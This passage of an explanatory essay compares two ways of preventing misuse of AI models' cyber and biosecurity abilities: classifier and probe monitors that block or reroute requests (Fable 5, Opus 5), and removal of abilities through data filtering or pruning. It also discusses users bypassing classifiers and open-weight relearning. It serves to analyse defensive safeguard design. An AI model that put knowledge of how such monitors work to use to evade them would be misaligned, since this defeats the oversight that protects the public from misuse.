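In June 2026, Anthropic offered the same underlying model under two names. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5, which lacked some of the safeguards, was for members of Project Glasswing, the organisations with access to Mythos Preview. Because both use the same model, Anthropic applies its safety results for Mythos 5 to Fable 5 "by extension".

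The difference is the classifiers that monitor requests for misuse. When a request to Fable 5 triggers one of them, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees that this has happened (The Hacker News, 2026). The cyber classifier covers a wide range of offensive work, including reconnaissance, writing exploits, and moving between machines in a network.

This arrangement meets only the weakest of the three standards of removal, because Fable 5's weights can still do everything that Mythos 5's can. But it doesn't show that a stronger standard can't be met, because a company that wants to sell the skill to some customers has a good reason to leave it in the weights even if the company could remove it.

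Opus 5 has a similar system with two stages. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic. It passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, and the two together determine whether to block them. Probing is easier than pruning because it requires only a pattern of activations that appears during hacking and not during other work, while pruning requires neurons or weights that other work doesn't depend on. Two abilities can share every neuron and still be easy to tell apart, as Python and Java were in the example with three features in two neurons.

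Classifiers can also draw distinctions that would be very hard to make in the weights. Anthropic lets Opus 5 search for flaws in source code, which mostly helps people who are securing their own software. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version. The two tasks overlap heavily, so removing the network's ability to search compiled programs would probably damage its ability to search source code.

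The policy can also change without new training. Opus 5's cyber safeguards match Fable 5's except that they permit searching source code, and Anthropic expects Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often. The size of this difference suggests that much of the work Fable 5 blocked was at least potentially legitimate. Security professionals can apply for exemptions. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Mythos Preview's system card, describes a "high risk dual use" category, which includes exploit development, and a milder one, which includes finding flaws. Anthropic planned to block most requests in the first category in future public models with strong cyber skills.

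### When removal is worth its cost

The case for removal is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then run the model without a classifier, and nobody can recall the copies. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post makes this argument against relying on refusals and input filters, and describes both as fragile even when a developer controls access. OpenAI seems to agree. According to Fortune (2025), the company filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data for a model whose weights it released.

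Removal can also protect a model whose weights a developer keeps private, because thieves might copy the weights and users might get around the classifiers. Anthropic describes breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". O'Brien and colleagues write that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering would be good evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability, which is a firmer basis for trust than evidence that it usually refuses.

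Filtering facts about dangerous viruses out of the training data seems reasonable, since most users never need them and the filter takes little computation. A developer could still serve the users who do need them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model a database of the missing knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. The model's ability to use dangerous information in its prompt, otherwise a weakness of filtering, would then let the developer control who benefits from that knowledge, but only while the developer runs the model.

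The case for access rules is strongest when the harmful ability and the useful one are nearly the same. A defender often needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and a programmer who can't recognise unsafe code will write more of it. A model without these skills would be less dangerous, but the software people wrote with it might be easier to attack. Removing them would also affect every user, so a hospital's security team would lose the same help as a criminal.

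Removing the skill from one model does less good if attackers can get it from another. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, people who thought the alarm about Mythos was exaggerated argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. This may mean that the benchmarks miss something important, that safeguards worked, or that the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared. In each case, a developer that removed the skill alone would have a weaker programming model and gain only part of the benefit.

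These arguments favour filtering for weapons-related biology and access rules for hacking, at least while the developer keeps the weights. A strong programming model with open weights remains a hard case. Classifiers won't protect it, since users can leave them out. Filtering might weaken its ability to write exploits, but its general programming skill would make that ability easier to relearn, and much of the material for relearning it is public. The developer may have to choose between withholding the weights and accepting that some users will restore the ability.
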